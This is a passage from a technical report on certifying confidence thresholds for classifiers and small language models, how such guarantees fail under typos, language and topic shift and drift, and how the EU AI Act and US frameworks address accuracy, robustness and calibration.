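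Certified thresholds are also more cautious than empirical ones. Across the 24 combinations certified at 15%, usefulness was about 7 percentage points lower than under the empirical rule. The loss was close to zero for the best classifiers, but it was 18 points for Jev on Aegis and 21 points, the largest loss, for the original Kev on WildGuardMix. Jev's empirical threshold on Aegis was more useful, but its error rate was 23.1%, above the 15% limit.

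The refusals at 15% did not always rule out a usable threshold. In 15 of the 23 cases, the empirical rule found no acceptable threshold either. It found one in the other eight, but only four of those thresholds stayed within the error budget on the test data.

When a model was refused a certificate, fine-tuning it worked better than relaxing the budget. At a 15% budget, the released version of Kev got a certificate on one dataset, and the fine-tuned version got one on all six. Fine-tuning took 37 minutes on a single graphics card, but most deployers would find it harder to get the thousands of labelled examples it needs. Jev was still more useful than the fine-tuned Kev on WildGuardMix, so it makes sense to test an existing model first.

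Certification often fails in other work too. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied three statistical bounds to 179 combinations of settings. Even with a 30% risk target, the bounds certified only 35 to 42 of them. A better bound seems unlikely to help if a model's confidence carries little information.

### Certified deferral for small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied a similar procedure to models that companies run on their own computers. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters stated a confidence with each answer. They answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA that often draw answers based on common misconceptions. A system would pass the question to a person whenever the model's stated confidence was below the threshold.

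Shen used 200 labelled questions per dataset and allowed a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold. For each candidate threshold, Shen calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is an upper limit on the true error rate, and certified the threshold if this limit was within the allowed error rate. This is equivalent to the binomial test from Learn Then Test. Like the grid method, Shen's method divides the 5% among all the candidates.

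With a 20% budget, only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset got a certificate:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two rows, the model would have met the budget even if it had answered everything. Deferral brings a model within its budget only in the third row. With a 10% budget, no combination got a certificate.

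The small sample is part of the reason. The models used about 20 different confidence levels on average, so each threshold had to pass at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. A model that accepted all 200 answers could then make at most 8 errors under a 10% budget, or 24 under a 20% budget. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science test questions right, so it too would have met the 20% budget by answering everything, but it got no certificate. A few extra errors among its 200 labelled answers would be enough to explain this. A refusal to certify a model therefore means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the model was shown to be unsafe.

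The models' stated confidence was also a weak signal of whether their answers were right. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets, and the highest AUROC was only 0.655. Shen corrected the confidences with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. On the science questions, this reduced the ECE of Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time and its AUROC was 0.516, so no threshold could make it safe.

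Shen proves that any correction that preserves the order of the confidences, not just Platt scaling, leaves the possible sets of accepted answers unchanged, so it can't improve the trade-off between coverage and errors. Such a correction does make the threshold easier to interpret.

All of Shen's questions were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to open-ended answers, where it is harder to decide what counts as an error. The study also covers only small, compressed models. Larger models could have more informative confidence, although Jev's results suggest that a deployer would still have to check this on each task.

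### The labelled cases must resemble the traffic

All of these guarantees apply only if the labelled cases are independent random draws from the same population as the requests the system will handle.

Shen found that the right answer was the first option in all 817 questions in the version of TruthfulQA that the study started from. A program that always chose the first option would have made no errors in 200 labelled questions and easily been certified, even with a 5% error budget. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program was right 24.8% of the time. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models in that test exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

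The labelled cases can also fail to be independent. If 50 of them come from the same customer, they may share one quirk, but the binomial formula would still count them as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Messoudi and Mansar kept only one document per search query to avoid this.

A certificate limits the average error rate across all accepted cases, so the rate for a particular group of users can be higher. If 90% of the accepted cases have an error rate of 2% and the other 10% have an error rate of 32%, the overall rate is 5%. A deployer who needs a limit for a particular group has to test that group separately, with enough labelled cases.

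Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. A company that plans to collect a new sample after a refusal should set the number of attempts in advance and divide the 10% among them.

Finally, a certificate applies only to the system as tested, so the company needs fresh labelled cases whenever the model, the prompt or the traffic changes.

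## Does the guarantee survive noise, new languages and drift?

Learn Then Test certifies a threshold only for requests like the labelled ones, and real traffic changes. People type badly, companies expand abroad, and customers ask about new products. Brom and Weigang measured how such changes affect a promised accuracy. In some of their tests, accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point, but that was enough to put it below the promised level, even though the model stayed well calibrated.

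### The models, the data and the baseline

The study compares two typed decision models, Jev and Laya. Jev is the commercial System One model described earlier, and Laya is a small model that anyone can download. Brom and Weigang tested Laya's multilingual version, which has 322 million parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning on 11,274 Portuguese requests.

Most of the data comes from MASSIVE, a public collection of short requests to a voice assistant in 52 language versions. For each request, the model picks what the user wants from five options. A promise of 95%, or a risk budget of 5%, means that at least 95% of the accepted answers are right.

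For the baseline, they treated 2,000 requests as the whole population. They drew a random sample of labelled cases, usually 1,000, chose a threshold from it, and checked that threshold on all 2,000 requests. They repeated this up to 10,000 times. A rule's guarantee failed if clearly more than 5% of the samples produced a threshold that missed the target accuracy. The simple rule, which picks the lowest threshold whose observed accuracy meets the target, failed in 147 of 190 settings. The guarantee held in all 190 for Learn Then Test, but it accepted fewer answers. Averaged over Jev's 18 settings, it accepted answers to 478 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 659 for the simple rule.

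Even a very small change in the data could undo this success. On about 3,000 further Portuguese requests from the same dataset, the fine-tuned Laya was right 96.5% of the time instead of 97.5%, and a 99% guarantee from Learn Then Test failed in 30% of samples.

Brom and Weigang wrote down their analyses of noise, languages and subjects before running them, but they treat the results as exploratory. Of the results described here, only the main drift test was confirmatory, and they fixed its success criterion in advance. They didn't register the baseline count of 147, but Messoudi and Mansar's earlier test also found that simple thresholds fail about half the time.

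### Typing errors

For the noise tests, Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text and applied them to altered requests. The table shows the effect of a mixture of swapped words, missing accents and punctuation, and typos in 10% of the words. The last two columns give the share of samples in which the threshold failed to meet a 95% guarantee. These thresholds come from a Bayesian method related to Learn Then Test.

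| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Broken, clean | Broken, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya as released, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya as released, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya fine-tuned, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

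The guarantee failed for Jev in 9 of the 12 conditions with typos or mixed noise, and for the fine-tuned Laya in 11. Learn Then Test itself did no better than the related method.

The size of the accuracy loss is a poor predictor of how often the guarantee fails. In English, the released Laya lost 7.2 points and its guarantee failed in 18% of samples, while Jev lost only 1.3 points and its guarantee failed in 75%. This is likely because Laya had to defer many requests to reach 95%, probably including many that it would have gotten wrong under noise. Jev could reach 95% while accepting almost everything, so nearly all its new errors went undetected.

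High confidence didn't protect answers either. When Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging typo, a single one changed the fine-tuned Laya's answer to 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. The answers they changed with a few typos had a median confidence of 0.9999 beforehand.

### Why a calibrated model can break its promise

The language test used the same requests in every language version of MASSIVE. Brom and Weigang chose Jev's threshold on English requests and applied it to the 51 other versions. A 95% guarantee held in eight of them: French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Vietnamese. It failed in the other 43, including Spanish, German and Dutch.

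Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every language, so a deployer who checked only calibration would have seen little cause for concern. The important quantity was the slack in the promise:

slack = accuracy among accepted answers − promised accuracy

In English, Jev accepted more than 99% of requests and was right on 96.2% of them, 1.2 points above the guaranteed accuracy. The guarantee held in every language where accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less, and in no others.

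The made-up example below shows how this can happen with perfect calibration. The model answers 1,000 requests in each of two languages, giving each answer a confidence of 98%, 80% or 40%. In both languages, the share of right answers at each level equals the stated confidence.

| | English | Second language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with confidence 0.98 | 900 | 800 |
| Answers with confidence 0.80 | 90 | 180 |
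| Answers with confidence 0.40 | 10 | 20 |
| Accepted at threshold 0.70 | 990 | 980 |
| Accuracy among those | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| Accepted at threshold 0.95 | 900 | 800 |
| Accuracy among those | 98.0% | 98.0% |

With a threshold of 0.70, 882 + 72 = 954 of the 990 accepted English answers are right. That is 96.4%, which is 1.4 points above the guaranteed 95%. In the second language, 784 + 144 = 928 of the 980 accepted answers are right, or 94.7%, so the guarantee fails. ECE is zero in both languages. The model's confidence is correctly lower in the second language, but the threshold is too low to reject enough of the less confident answers.

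The size of the shortfall varies by language. In 19 of the 43 languages where the guarantee failed, Jev's overall accuracy was still at least 94%, at most about a point below the 95% that a 5% error budget requires. In Javanese it was 86.7%, an error rate of 13.3%. A deployer should therefore check the accuracy in each language as well as the number of languages that pass.

### A stricter threshold makes coverage unequal

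In the example, a threshold of 0.95 meets the guarantee in both languages but defers twice as many requests in the second. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found a similar pattern in three commercial decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Following a written plan, they tested the models on 1,000 MASSIVE requests in 51 languages, with 59 options and a threshold of 0.9.

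OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, for example, recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the system would accept only the English answer. Across all requests, the system accepted 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In every language and with all three models, at most 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong.

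Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Even on requests that a model got right in both languages, it accepted the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. ECE was again a poor warning sign. For gpt-6-luna, ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of the English value, while coverage differed by up to 32 points.

As a result, some users get slower service. With gpt-6-luna, 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person even though the model's answer was correct, compared with 22% of English requests.

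A high confidence threshold doesn't always keep errors low. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate among gpt-6-luna's accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu, the highest of any language. Calibration differed between languages on this task, so answers given with the same confidence were more likely to be right in some languages than in others.

### New subjects

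Brom and Weigang also applied their method to four other tasks: sorting news into categories, judging the mood of financial tweets, rating political claims, and detecting fake news in Portuguese. They chose new thresholds for each task using 1,000 labelled cases. The table shows how many of 1,000 requests Learn Then Test accepted with a 95% guarantee.

| Subject | Jev: accuracy | Jev: ECE | Jev: accepted | Fine-tuned Laya: accuracy | Fine-tuned Laya: accepted |
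| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice assistant, Portuguese | 94.7% | 0.020 | 974 | 96.0% | 996 |
| News categories | 81.7% | 0.076 | 529 | 83.1% | 331 |
| Financial tweets | 72.8% | 0.171 | 0 | 92.6% | 532 |
| Political claims | 31.9% | 0.162 | 0 | 32.4% | 0 |
| Fake news, Portuguese | 71.6% | 0.087 | 6 | 98.1% | 999 |

Jev's excellent calibration on voice requests was a poor guide to its calibration elsewhere. Learn Then Test's guarantee still held in 39 of 40 settings, but often because the method accepted no answers. No threshold could have worked for political claims, because only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right. The claim alone may not contain enough information to give it one of six ratings. When Brom and Weigang reduced the choice to the false side or the true side, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were right.

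The fine-tuned Laya's apparent success on fake news depended partly on punctuation, and removing it cut accuracy by 34 points. The model had learned that fake articles in this dataset contain more quotation marks and exclamation marks. More labelled articles from the same source would have the same pattern, so a certificate based on them couldn't reveal the problem.

Corrections to confidence also transfer poorly in models that write out their reasoning. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their method needs no answer key. The model answers each practice question twice, and the method learns to predict whether the two answers will agree. For a new question, the model answers only once, and the method converts the predicted agreement into a confidence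 score. One version uses token probabilities as input, and another uses the model's internal state.

The table gives average ECE when the practice questions come from the same dataset as the test questions and when they come from a different one.

| Source of confidence | Maths, same set | Maths, different set | General questions, same set | General questions, different set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
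| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Internal state, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Correcting the token probabilities more than halved ECE on maths when the practice questions matched the test questions. When the correction came from the other maths set, ECE was higher than with no correction. The version that uses the model's internal state was less affected by this mismatch, but its ECE on maths still doubled. Results for agreement with 100 further answers barely changed, because the tester measures agreement afresh on every question and has no correction to go out of date, but this method takes a lot of compute.

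When the language of the maths questions changed instead, the internal-state version had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities. A correction can therefore still help after a shift, but deployers need labelled cases from the new setting to find out whether it does. Zollo and colleagues measured only the quality of the confidence scores, so the study doesn't show whether a threshold's guarantee would have held.

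### Rewording the question

The developer of a decision model also writes the question that the model answers about each request. *TypedBench* tests how much the wording of this question matters, using tasks whose right answers follow from a stated rule. In one task, the model sets a support ticket's priority from the urgency of the problem, then raises it one level if the customer is angry and another if the customer is a business on the top plan.

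Rewording this rule, without trying to mislead the model, changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. The corresponding figures were 12 to 18 points for three sizes of the open model Kev, and 7 and 15 points for two versions of Laya. On a phishing task, replacing the question with "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" lowered Jev's accuracy by 23 points.

*TypedBench* reports these effects as changes in accuracy, not as violations of the guarantee. But a guarantee met with only one or two points to spare would survive a 20-point fall in accuracy only if nearly all the new errors had confidences below the threshold. Jev can be confident even when the correct answer is unclear. When *TypedBench* removed the customer's plan from the ticket, so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave its top choice an average probability of 0.89.

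Jev was underconfident on all six questions in the main test, and underconfidence can be harmful too. In a variant of the phishing task, a missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the policy with the lowest expected loss was to flag any email with at least a 4.8% chance of being phishing. Jev gave nearly every genuine email a higher chance of being phishing than that, and the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails.

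Developers control the wording of the question, unlike that of customers' requests, so they can choose one version, certify the threshold with it, and recertify after any edit.

### Drift over time

Traffic can also change while a system is running. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests with a change partway through. In some streams, new types of request appeared. In others, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, as might happen when a company reassigns tasks between departments. A third kind switched from Portuguese to English, which hardly hurt the model's performance.

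The confirmatory test evaluated an automatic retraining loop that checks 5% of the accepted answers, retrains the model when their accuracy is almost certainly below 95%, and then chooses a new threshold. To pass, the loop had to cost less than retraining every 3,000 requests in at least two of the three kinds of stream. It failed because it cost less only in the harmless kind.

The loop was slow to retrain because each block of 500 requests gave it about 25 checked answers. When new types of request appeared, accuracy among accepted answers fell by about 6 points, which adds only 1.5 errors to a sample of 25. The loop typically retrained for the first time about 1,900 requests after the change.

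The table compares several responses to the two harmful changes. A review costs 1 and an undetected error costs 10, so reviewing everything would cost 1.0 per request. "Broken" is the share of post-change blocks in which accuracy among accepted answers was below 95%.

| Response | New types: cost | New types: broken | Swapped labels: cost | Swapped labels: broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
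| Do nothing | 0.920 | 94% | 0.883 | 96% |
| Retraining loop | 0.764 | 86% | 0.825 | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 83% | 0.806 | 62% |
| Track accuracy at each confidence level | 0.742 | 57% | 0.781 | 38% |
| Track it, but forget old labels faster | 0.728 | 26% | 0.762 | 22% |
| Choose a new threshold for every block | 0.668 | 37% | 0.773 | 21% |

Choosing a new threshold for every block with Learn Then Test worked better than retraining, without changing the model. But it needed many more reviews, using 302 labels per 1,000 requests in the streams with new types and 572 in the streams with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. Forgetting old labels faster did about as well at meeting the guarantee. Both comparisons are exploratory, and choosing a new threshold for every block had come last in the tuning runs, which used shorter streams.

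No response to the change reliably preserved the guarantee. A labelled sample reflects earlier traffic, so any automatic method lags behind an abrupt change. When accuracy falls this much, a person should decide whether the model can keep acting alone.

Changes as severe as the simulated ones do occur in real data. On news headlines from 2012 to 2022, a model that received no updates lost at least two points of accuracy at five of the ten year-to-year transitions, and up to 37 points at one of them. Drift was mild at the other five, so frequent retraining there would mostly waste effort.

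### Which repairs are worth their cost?

The most dependable fix is to label cases from every population the system serves. With thresholds chosen in English, the released Laya met a 95% guarantee in only one of the 51 other languages. With 1,000 labelled cases from each language and Learn Then Test, it met the guarantee in 35, but mostly because it accepted so few requests (45 of 1,000 in the median language). For the fine-tuned Laya, the same change raised the number of languages from 6 to 20, and it accepted 752 of 1,000 requests in the median language. Brom and Weigang tested each language on a single set of 1,000 requests, so a language close to the limit could fail by chance.

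Smaller samples may produce no certificate. Yao and colleagues applied Learn Then Test separately in each language, allowing a 5% risk budget and a 10% chance of wrong certification. The table shows the share of attempts that certified a threshold.

| Labelled cases per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
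| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Setting a separate threshold for each of 51 languages takes 25,500 labeled cases, at 500 per language. Separate thresholds also don't make the service equal across languages. When Yao and colleagues aimed for a 5% error rate in every language, the models still accepted 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in other languages on average, because the models' confidence was less useful for finding errors in the other languages.

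Translating requests into English needs no labels, only an extra model call for each request. With GPT-5.4 mini as the translator, Yao and colleagues reduced the gap on requests that the models got right in both languages from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. Swahili coverage with gpt-6-luna rose from 36% to 58%, but the error rate among accepted answers also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%.

MASSIVE may overstate this method's benefit because its non-English requests were translated from English, and translating them back sometimes reproduced the original sentence. The improvement remained when Yao and colleagues excluded these exact matches. They also tested requests that native speakers wrote in five African languages, and the models again accepted the English translations more often, by 13 to 32 points.

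Translating requests doesn't restore a guarantee by itself. After translation, average accuracy in the other languages was still two to three points below English, which is more than Jev's slack. A deployer who translates requests should therefore label some of the translated requests and use them to choose the threshold. Translating the question and the options into the user's language widened the gap for gpt-6-luna and made no detectable difference for the other two models.

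Anyone already fine-tuning a model can improve it with little extra work by training on noisy text. Brom and Weigang added random noise to half of Laya's training requests, which raised accuracy on noisy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6% without reducing it on clean text. That is still below 95%, so a system that accepted nearly everything would probably still fail to meet a 95% guarantee. The labelled cases used to choose the threshold also need realistic noise.

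A deployer could also create more slack by setting a higher target than necessary, but this can greatly reduce the number of requests the model accepts. In English, Jev accepted 994 of 1,000 requests with a 95% promise and only 447 with a 99% promise. Part of the drop comes from rounding. Jev reports probabilities to two decimals and gives about three quarters of its answers a confidence of exactly 1.00, so no threshold can separate the better answers in that group from the worse ones.

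### Do these results apply to chat models and agents?

Any system that accepts answers above a threshold loses its guarantee if accuracy among the accepted answers falls by more than the slack, whether those answers are options from a list or long reports. Shen's thresholds for small chat models also failed when they were moved from science questions to questions about misconceptions.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize. Most of these tests used short requests with a fixed list of options. A larger model may handle typing errors better, as Jev did compared with Laya, and may lose less accuracy in other languages. The figure of 8 languages out of 51 comes from one model, one task and one guarantee, and a model with five points of slack would have met the guarantee in many more.

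Agents could well do worse. On the general-assistant tasks in Princeton's tests, paraphrasing lowered their accuracy much more on average than typing errors lowered Jev's, so a guarantee with a margin of one or two points would probably fail.

Chat models and agents are also harder to recertify after a change. A person can label a voice request in seconds, but checking a long answer or a completed task may take minutes or hours. Checking hundreds of fresh cases for each language, subject and new version would therefore be a major expense, and a company that can't afford it has little basis for promising an error rate.

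## How do laws and risk frameworks decide where a model may be used?

Rules on AI usually start from what a system is for and how much harm it could do in that use. They then require adequate performance, but mostly don't set numerical thresholds. For example, if a lender wants to screen loan applications with a language model, the company that provides the system usually decides how accurate, calibrated and robust it must be.

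Laws and risk frameworks classify the uses of a model, while the scores and tiers proposed by researchers rate the model itself. An application's category, such as "high-risk" in EU law, depends on what the application does, whereas Salla and colleagues assign a model to a tier, such as "use with human oversight", based on its test results. Retraining a model can therefore change its tier while its use category stays the same. If the same model is moved to another job, the category can change even though the test results haven't.

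### The EU's use categories

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, has four levels, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) summarises in plain words:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the use. Some forms of social scoring are an example.
- High risk: the system could affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights, as in credit assessment or recruitment. The provider has extensive duties on documentation, risk management and control.
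- Limited risk: users must be told certain things, for instance that they are talking to an AI system.
- Minimal risk: there are no specific requirements. Spell checkers are an example.

A system can be high-risk because it has a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services.

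AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a plain-text copy of the original law, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. A system's accuracy therefore doesn't affect its category, even though fewer errors make harm less likely. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the purpose, so a bank can't escape the high-risk category by having an employee make the final decision.

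Under the draft, the same model with the same error rate may or may not be high-risk, depending on its exact purpose. A system is high-risk if it scores people for mortgages or consumer credit, but not if it scores companies from their balance sheets or is used only for travel loans or premium credit cards, which the European Commission doesn't count as essential services. Tools for detecting financial fraud are also exempt.

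The Act also exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list but which only do narrow or preparatory tasks. The draft's examples from public benefits are close to what many organisations want from language models:

| Tool for an official who decides on benefits | Category in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports, which the official must also review | Exempt |
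| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Answers legal questions about the applicant's case | High-risk |
| Flags applications that may be fraudulent | High-risk |

The exemptions seem reasonable if the official checks the material. But a summary that leaves out a diagnosis could change the decision as much as bad legal advice, and a busy official may not notice the omission. Since an exempt tool doesn't have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, the deployer has to decide how much testing it needs.

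Providers make this assessment themselves, but they must document it and register the exempt system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which rules it out for nearly all credit scoring. Providers also can't qualify by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system, and does the same for groups of AI agents.

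The EU AI Act sorts models in one place, by imposing extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because that threshold measures the scale of training, it treats a badly calibrated model the same as a well-calibrated one trained with the same amount of computation.

### What the Act asks about accuracy and robustness

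The main performance requirements for high-risk systems are in Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the wording from before the Act's 2026 amendment. High-risk systems must:

- achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle;
- come with instructions that state their accuracy and how the provider measured it;
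- be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people;
- resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave.

The article sets no minimum values and does not contain the words "calibration" or "confidence". It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

The EU AI Act's concept of robustness is broad enough to cover typing errors, paraphrases and tool faults, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both as resilience against disruptions to performance, and tries to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research so that standards can make them measurable. Retained accuracy would be an obvious measure, but a provider can't tell from the phrase "as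 resilient as possible" whether a model that keeps 90% of its accuracy is resilient enough.

Article 13 covers the instructions that providers must give to deployers. In the version that took effect in July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the accuracy and robustness that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect either. This rule could be useful for a model like Jev, whose guarantee was set on English requests and failed in most other languages. If Jev were part of a high-risk system for customers in many countries, its provider would have to disclose a problem like that.

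Article 13 doesn't mention calibration or confidence either, but it arguably covers them indirectly, because it requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. If a credit tool reports a 4% chance of default for a group of borrowers and 12% of them default, a bank that takes that figure literally will misinterpret the output. But the wording could also be read as allowing this if the provider's instructions say that the number is only meant for ranking applicants.

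Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring pass marks. Providers must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, then test high-risk systems against them. A provider could meet this requirement by setting a maximum error rate among accepted answers and using Learn Then Test to certify that the system stays within it. It could also choose a much weaker test, since the Act lets the provider judge first what is suitable.

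### Later deadlines and missing standards

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that installs a screening tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules as long as it leaves the design alone. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change.

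One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but the law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work.

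The standards on accuracy and robustness are among the furthest behind. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed the logging, transparency and human oversight parts of a planned "trustworthiness framework" among the major drafts. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards institute, shows that the fourth part, on accuracy, and the fifth, on robustness, began as projects on 4 August, 16 months before the first deadline.

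Even when finished, these documents may not contain the numbers that a lender is looking for. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the accuracy part will provide terminology, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. Such a standard seems unlikely to set one minimum accuracy for both credit scoring and exam marking. It could still help by specifying how many test cases to use, which alterations to apply, and how to report uncertainty. Portail Qualité also lists an international standard in development on evaluating the accuracy of language systems.

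### Three American frameworks

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map (understand the context and possible harms), measure and manage. It treats accuracy and robustness as parts of being "valid and reliable". Under the framework, organisations should document how far test results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. Systems should also fail safely when they go beyond the limits of their knowledge, which is one purpose of deferral.

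NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't list calibration among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI covers a related problem, "confabulation", in which a model confidently states false content. The framework explicitly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so it sets no pass marks. It can still have legal effects. Texas's AI law, for example, offers a defence to companies that find their own violations and otherwise follow the NIST supplement or a similar framework.

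American bank supervisors have much longer experience with models. Their 2011 guidance told banks to check how small changes in the inputs affect a model's output, and to compare its predictions with what happened. Those are basic tests of robustness and calibration. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

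The new model risk management guidance will be of little use to a lender with a language model. It explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chat model that does the same job. KPMG notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones, so separate guidance may follow.

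The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, as saying that the guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but KPMG explains that they can still act when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaks another law.

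The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more direct power, because companies can't sell most higher-risk medical devices without its permission. It sorts devices into three classes by intended use and risk. Under US law, some software for doctors isn't a device if it meets several conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Human review can therefore help take software outside the FDA's rules, whereas under the AI Act it only helps to show that a task is narrow or preparatory.

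In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit, including tests on data that represent the intended patients and clinical sites, results for relevant subgroups, and plans for detecting a loss of performance after release. These mostly concern robustness to distribution shift. The FDA at most asks makers to describe calibration. The draft sets no general minimum for accuracy, and FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, but the agency can refuse a device if the evidence is too weak.

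| Framework | Calibration | Robustness | General minimum values | Binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Not named in Articles 13 and 15 | Required | None | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Not a listed characteristic | Recommended | None | No |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Generative AI excluded | Generative AI excluded | None | No |
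| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Description at most | Recommended, mainly across patients and sites | None | No, but the FDA's decision on the device is |

These laws and frameworks cover robustness much more than calibration. One likely reason is that lawmakers assume an AI system gives answers and a person decides whether to trust them. When a company lets software accept or defer each answer, that decision depends partly on the confidence score, and the frameworks give little guidance on whether the score is reliable enough for this use.

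### Developers' own rules

Companies that rent out language models also restrict their use by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance, employment and medicine. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, a qualified professional must review output for high-risk uses such as legal, medical and financial advice before it is final, and the customer must tell people that AI was involved. These requirements apply when the output goes to consumers, not when one business uses it to serve another.

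Neither policy requires the customer to measure accuracy, calibration or robustness. Requiring a person to review every output is like setting an acceptance threshold that no answer can pass, however good the model is. This is a sensible default for a developer that can't inspect each customer's system. But it relies on reviewers to catch the errors, and the customer loses most of the savings that a calibrated model could bring.

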